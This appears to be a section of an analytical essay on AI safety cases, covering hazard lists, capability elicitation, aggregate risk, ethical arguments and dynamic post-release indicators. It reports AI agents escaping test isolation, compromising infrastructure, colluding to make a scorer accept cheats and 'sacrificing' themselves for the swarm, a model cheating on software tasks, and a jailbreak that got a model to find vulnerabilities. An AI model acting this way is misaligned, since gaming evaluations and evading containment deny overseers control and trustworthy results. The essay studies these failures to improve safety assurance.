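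λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Here V is the change from the previous dose, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Changes of up to 0.75 carry no penalty, and above that the penalty grows with the size of the change. After retraining, the rate of large changes fell to 8%. A reviewer can follow this evidence from the clinical hazard to the change in training to the result. The rate is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the developer would need a separate argument that 8% is acceptable.

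M's developer would find this harder, because no single number measures "help with a dangerous pathogen". The developer could still compare M with a smaller model trained on unfiltered data. METR has proposed similar work on agents that misbehave, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind, and in the most thorough investigations they would remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed. This requires retraining the model, so a developer could do it for only a few questions.

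Organisational evidence is easier to collect. Feakins and colleagues criticise a paper by Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think such arguments matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. An incident at Anthropic supports their view. Nobody noticed for eleven months that biological classifiers were switched off, and no test of the model would have revealed that failure to notice. Habli and colleagues add that human oversight is weak protection if staff don't feel able to disagree with an AI system. A developer could report how often its reviewers overrule the model and what happened to the last few employees who objected to a release.

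A safety case can include all of this evidence, but the developer has to attach it to the right claim. For example, a good safety culture supports the claim that somebody would notice a broken filter, but it doesn't establish that M is safe. The evidence also has to carry over from one stage to the next. Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for parts of development, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's separate reviews for training, internal use and release would have this weakness if each one started from scratch.

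### Hazards nobody listed

A developer tests for the hazards it has listed. Some lists are short out of habit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. But even a careful team can't show that its list is complete, and evidence of a hazard missing from the list may go unused because no claim in the safety case depends on it.

This may have happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests, and some of the problems were impossible to solve. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation found that the agents had wider aims than stealing the answers, according to Mother Jones'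 *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). About 1,200 of them were working together to make an automated scorer accept their cheats, and the attack became part of their research into how to exploit the scorer.

Suppose the safety case for such a test claims that agents cannot affect anything outside it, but considers only two possible sources of a breakout, a malicious employee and a model trying to escape from its developer. It would leave out agents that break out to get a higher score. A monitor that watches for a model copying its own files would miss agents gathering information about a scorer. Shutting down any agent caught breaking the rules might not deter the others, because some agents said they were "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm. OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety case for the tests, so outsiders can't check which motives it considered.

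One sign of the problem came earlier, when METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. In an argument about capability, cheating is a reason to distrust the scores, but it takes another step to see that a model that cheats might also break out of the test to do so.

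The best remedy is for the developer to claim that no agent can reach the internet from the test environment, whatever its goal, and to test this by instructing capable agents to escape. The claim would then cover agents that escape to get better scores, even if nobody had predicted that they would. But the developer would still need to find every way out, and OpenAI's models escaped partly by exploiting vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure.

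Habli and colleagues propose another remedy, a separate "confidence argument" about how people drew up, reviewed and updated the list of hazards. This can show that those people were careful, but not that the list is complete. A developer could also keep a log of odd behaviour that doesn't bear on any existing claim, and have somebody consider what else each entry might lead to. These measures make a safety case less dependent on its list of hazards, but it still can't include evidence about a hazard that nobody has imagined.

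Even after an incident, evidence about motive may be uncertain. METR's three investigators had too many records to read by hand in the time available, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one.

### The most a model could do

An inability argument would ideally include evidence of the most a model could ever do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't provide this evidence, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do.

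In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer that had treated 5% as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated what it could do.

The best substitute is the claim that no attacker could get more out of M than its testers did, because the testers had advantages such as permission to fine-tune it. That claim depends on keeping M's files secure, because a thief could fine-tune a stolen copy too. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests used in 2024 were missing dangerous capabilities or important routes to harm.

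The substitute fails when the model is the threat, since a misaligned model may be better at using its abilities than its testers are at finding them. Fine-tuning helps less here because it needs examples, and while people can train a model on known kinds of software flaw, they can't write examples of a kind that only the model would discover.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed tests can't prove a limit on what a model can do, but they go too far in saying that such tests provide no strong evidence that a capability is absent. A model that still can't follow a simple laboratory protocol after months of determined training is very unlikely to design a new pathogen. A safety case can therefore include good evidence that a weak model lacks a dangerous capability, but not much for a model that is close to having it.

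### Harms that add up, and benefits lost

A safety case covers one system, so the total risk from an industry could be unacceptable even if every safety case in it is sound. Suppose a regulator accepts a 0.1% chance per year that a model causes a catastrophe, and 100 models each carry that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 9.5%.

Other harms never appear as an incident. If most of a country's students wrote their essays with a few similar models, schools might become worse at teaching people to reason, even if no single answer did any damage. Feakins and colleagues mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can reinforce bias and cause psychological harm. Definitions of catastrophe that start at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage exclude sycophancy. *The safety failures we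 are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs may miss failures in organisations and in the wider system of models and users. It offers a framework to prompt people writing safety cases to consider these failures. By its own account, the paper does not establish how common they are, so its evidence shows that they are plausible but not how large they are.

Anthropic tried once to look beyond its own models, when it claimed that the risk from automated research would stay very low if every developer had similar models and practices. But it cannot check whether its competitors meet that condition. A regulator, or an outside body with access to several companies, would have to write the argument about total risk.

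Habli and colleagues make a more ambitious attempt in their BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument. They place the safety of the AI model beneath the safety of the whole system that uses it, and both beneath an ethical argument. The ethical argument uses four principles from medicine: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Its central claim is that everyone affected gets a fair share of the benefits, the remaining risk and the limits on their autonomy. Narrower claims include that no group bears risk without benefit and that using the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

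This structure has a place for benefits, whereas the cyber template included the assumption that somebody had already weighed them. M's developer would have to say what people would lose if it withheld M, such as help for a small hospital with no specialist on duty. It would also have to ask whether the patients who benefit are the same people who would suffer if M helped an attacker.

The wider claim, however, is harder to test. A high score on the laboratory problems would refute the claim that M fails them, but two reviewers could agree on every fact about M and still disagree about whether it treats people fairly. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into specific requirements. They illustrate one with a robot that helps people with limited movement get dressed at home. The people concerned turn principles such as privacy and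 dignity into rules, and software checks the rules for conflicts. A rule that the robot must close the curtains before the user undresses would be easy to test.

This works because the designers know the user, the room and the task. Another example is a satellite system for detecting wildfires, which must identify 95% of the active fires it photographs in its area and raise no more false alarms than the current service's average of 52 a month. These requirements balance missed fires against the wasted journeys that false alarms cause, and anyone can check whether the system meets them. M, by contrast, has no single task, and its developer couldn't identify everyone it affects.

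A wider claim could also make it easier to accept too much risk, because a developer that wants to release M has an incentive to overstate the benefits. British safety law partly addresses this by requiring the person responsible to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the improvement, so a small saving can't justify a large danger. BIG's separate arguments for harm and benefit also let a reader judge the harm alone.

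BIG therefore works for a system with a known job and known users. It also helps where ethics directly affects a protection, for example when staff need to feel free to overrule the AI. For a general-purpose model, it includes the right questions but no tests to answer them. The developer should still set a limit on the risk of catastrophe that no benefit can offset, and give decision-makers a separate account of fairness and benefits.

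### Evidence that arrives after release

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it couldn't have had the evidence from months of public use that later reassured METR. But it could have said in advance which events after release would show that its argument was wrong.

This is the idea behind dynamic safety cases, which people keep updating with data from operation. Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), and Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI in 2024. The developer links a claim to a measurement, called a safety performance indicator, and sets a limit at which it must review the claim. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires such indicators. Defeaters are a good source of them, and *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes this approach.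 For M, one doubt is that somebody will find better prompts. The developer could therefore repeat the 60 laboratory problems every month with the best agent software available and reopen the case if M solves more than nine.

Data from operation can also change confidence in a claim, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) reviews some work that uses it this way. Suppose the developer claims that M's filter misses fewer than 2% of harmful requests. Before release, it missed 2 of 200. A reviewer who began by treating every miss rate as equally likely should be about 77% confident in the claim. After release, staff secretly send the filter another 400 harmful requests of the same kind, and it misses 12. The reviewer's confidence should fall to about 23%, and the developer should reopen the argument. The developer needs these secret requests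 because it can't count real attacks that it never noticed.

The safety argument for Claude Fable 5 was reopened without an agreed indicator. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the US government, AISI, Anthropic and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

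On June 12, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of what followed. The table shows how Amazon's finding affected three of Anthropic's claims.

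| Claim about Fable 5 | Effect of Amazon's finding |
|---|---|
| The safeguards block requests to find vulnerabilities | Contradicted, for one technique |
| Nobody has found a universal jailbreak | Still true, because the technique was narrow |
| The model gives attackers no unique offensive capability | In doubt until somebody compared it with other models |

Anthropic made that comparison after the suspension. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Most of this is Anthropic's own account. The government gave no details of its concern in its June 12 letter, so outsiders can't compare the two sides' reasoning.

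The 99% figure applies to one technique and is weak evidence about any found later. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and a narrow safety case would not record that loss of benefit. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of changing a system after release against the risk of leaving it alone. Here that would mean comparing the danger of a narrow bypass with the classifier's disruption of users' work.

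If the two sides had agreed on an indicator before release, they would have had a specific question to settle. For example, they might have agreed to reopen the case only if a bypass gave attackers more help than other public models could. Someone could then have made that comparison before every customer was cut off. The government might still have insisted on a stricter limit and suspended the model, but everyone would have known the reason for the suspension.

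Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These scores could serve as indicators, but the proposal doesn't set a score at which a developer must withdraw a model. The first criterion also becomes more lenient over time, because each new model adds to what the public can already do, and a jailbreak that would once have been alarming may look harmless months later.

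A dynamic safety case can therefore include evidence from use, as long as the warning comes before serious harm and the developer can still act on it. Anthropic could act on a warning about Fable 5 because it could switch the model off. A developer couldn't do that with an open-weight model that thousands of people had copied, and the warning would come too late if the first sign of harm was an outbreak of disease.

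### Judgement that resists being broken into claims

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, later wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Mother Jones reports. She had seen more of the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI, so anyone deciding whether to release a similar model should want to know what she thinks. But no test measures the distance to an AI takeover, so if a colleague who had read the same records said 20%, nobody could show which of them was right.

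Safety cases could include such a judgement by using Assurance 2.0, which lets reviewers raise a doubt as vague as a feeling that something is wrong. A reviewer could attach Cotra's remark to a claim that the developer can contain its agents. The developer would then have to ask her what prompted the remark. Part of her answer might become specific claims, such as how readily agents cooperate, and the rest might remain an impression.

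Because the developer has the burden of proof, an expert's unexplained worry can be a good reason to delay a release, but unexplained confidence can't justify one. Letting any worry block a release indefinitely would be unworkable, but whoever overrules a worry can at least put the reasons in writing.

Developers can also check whose judgement to trust. Before testers fine-tune M and repeat the 60 problems, each specialist could write down how many M will solve. Developers would then give the accurate specialists' judgement more weight on questions that no test can settle, although specialists who predict test scores well may be no better than others at predicting catastrophes.
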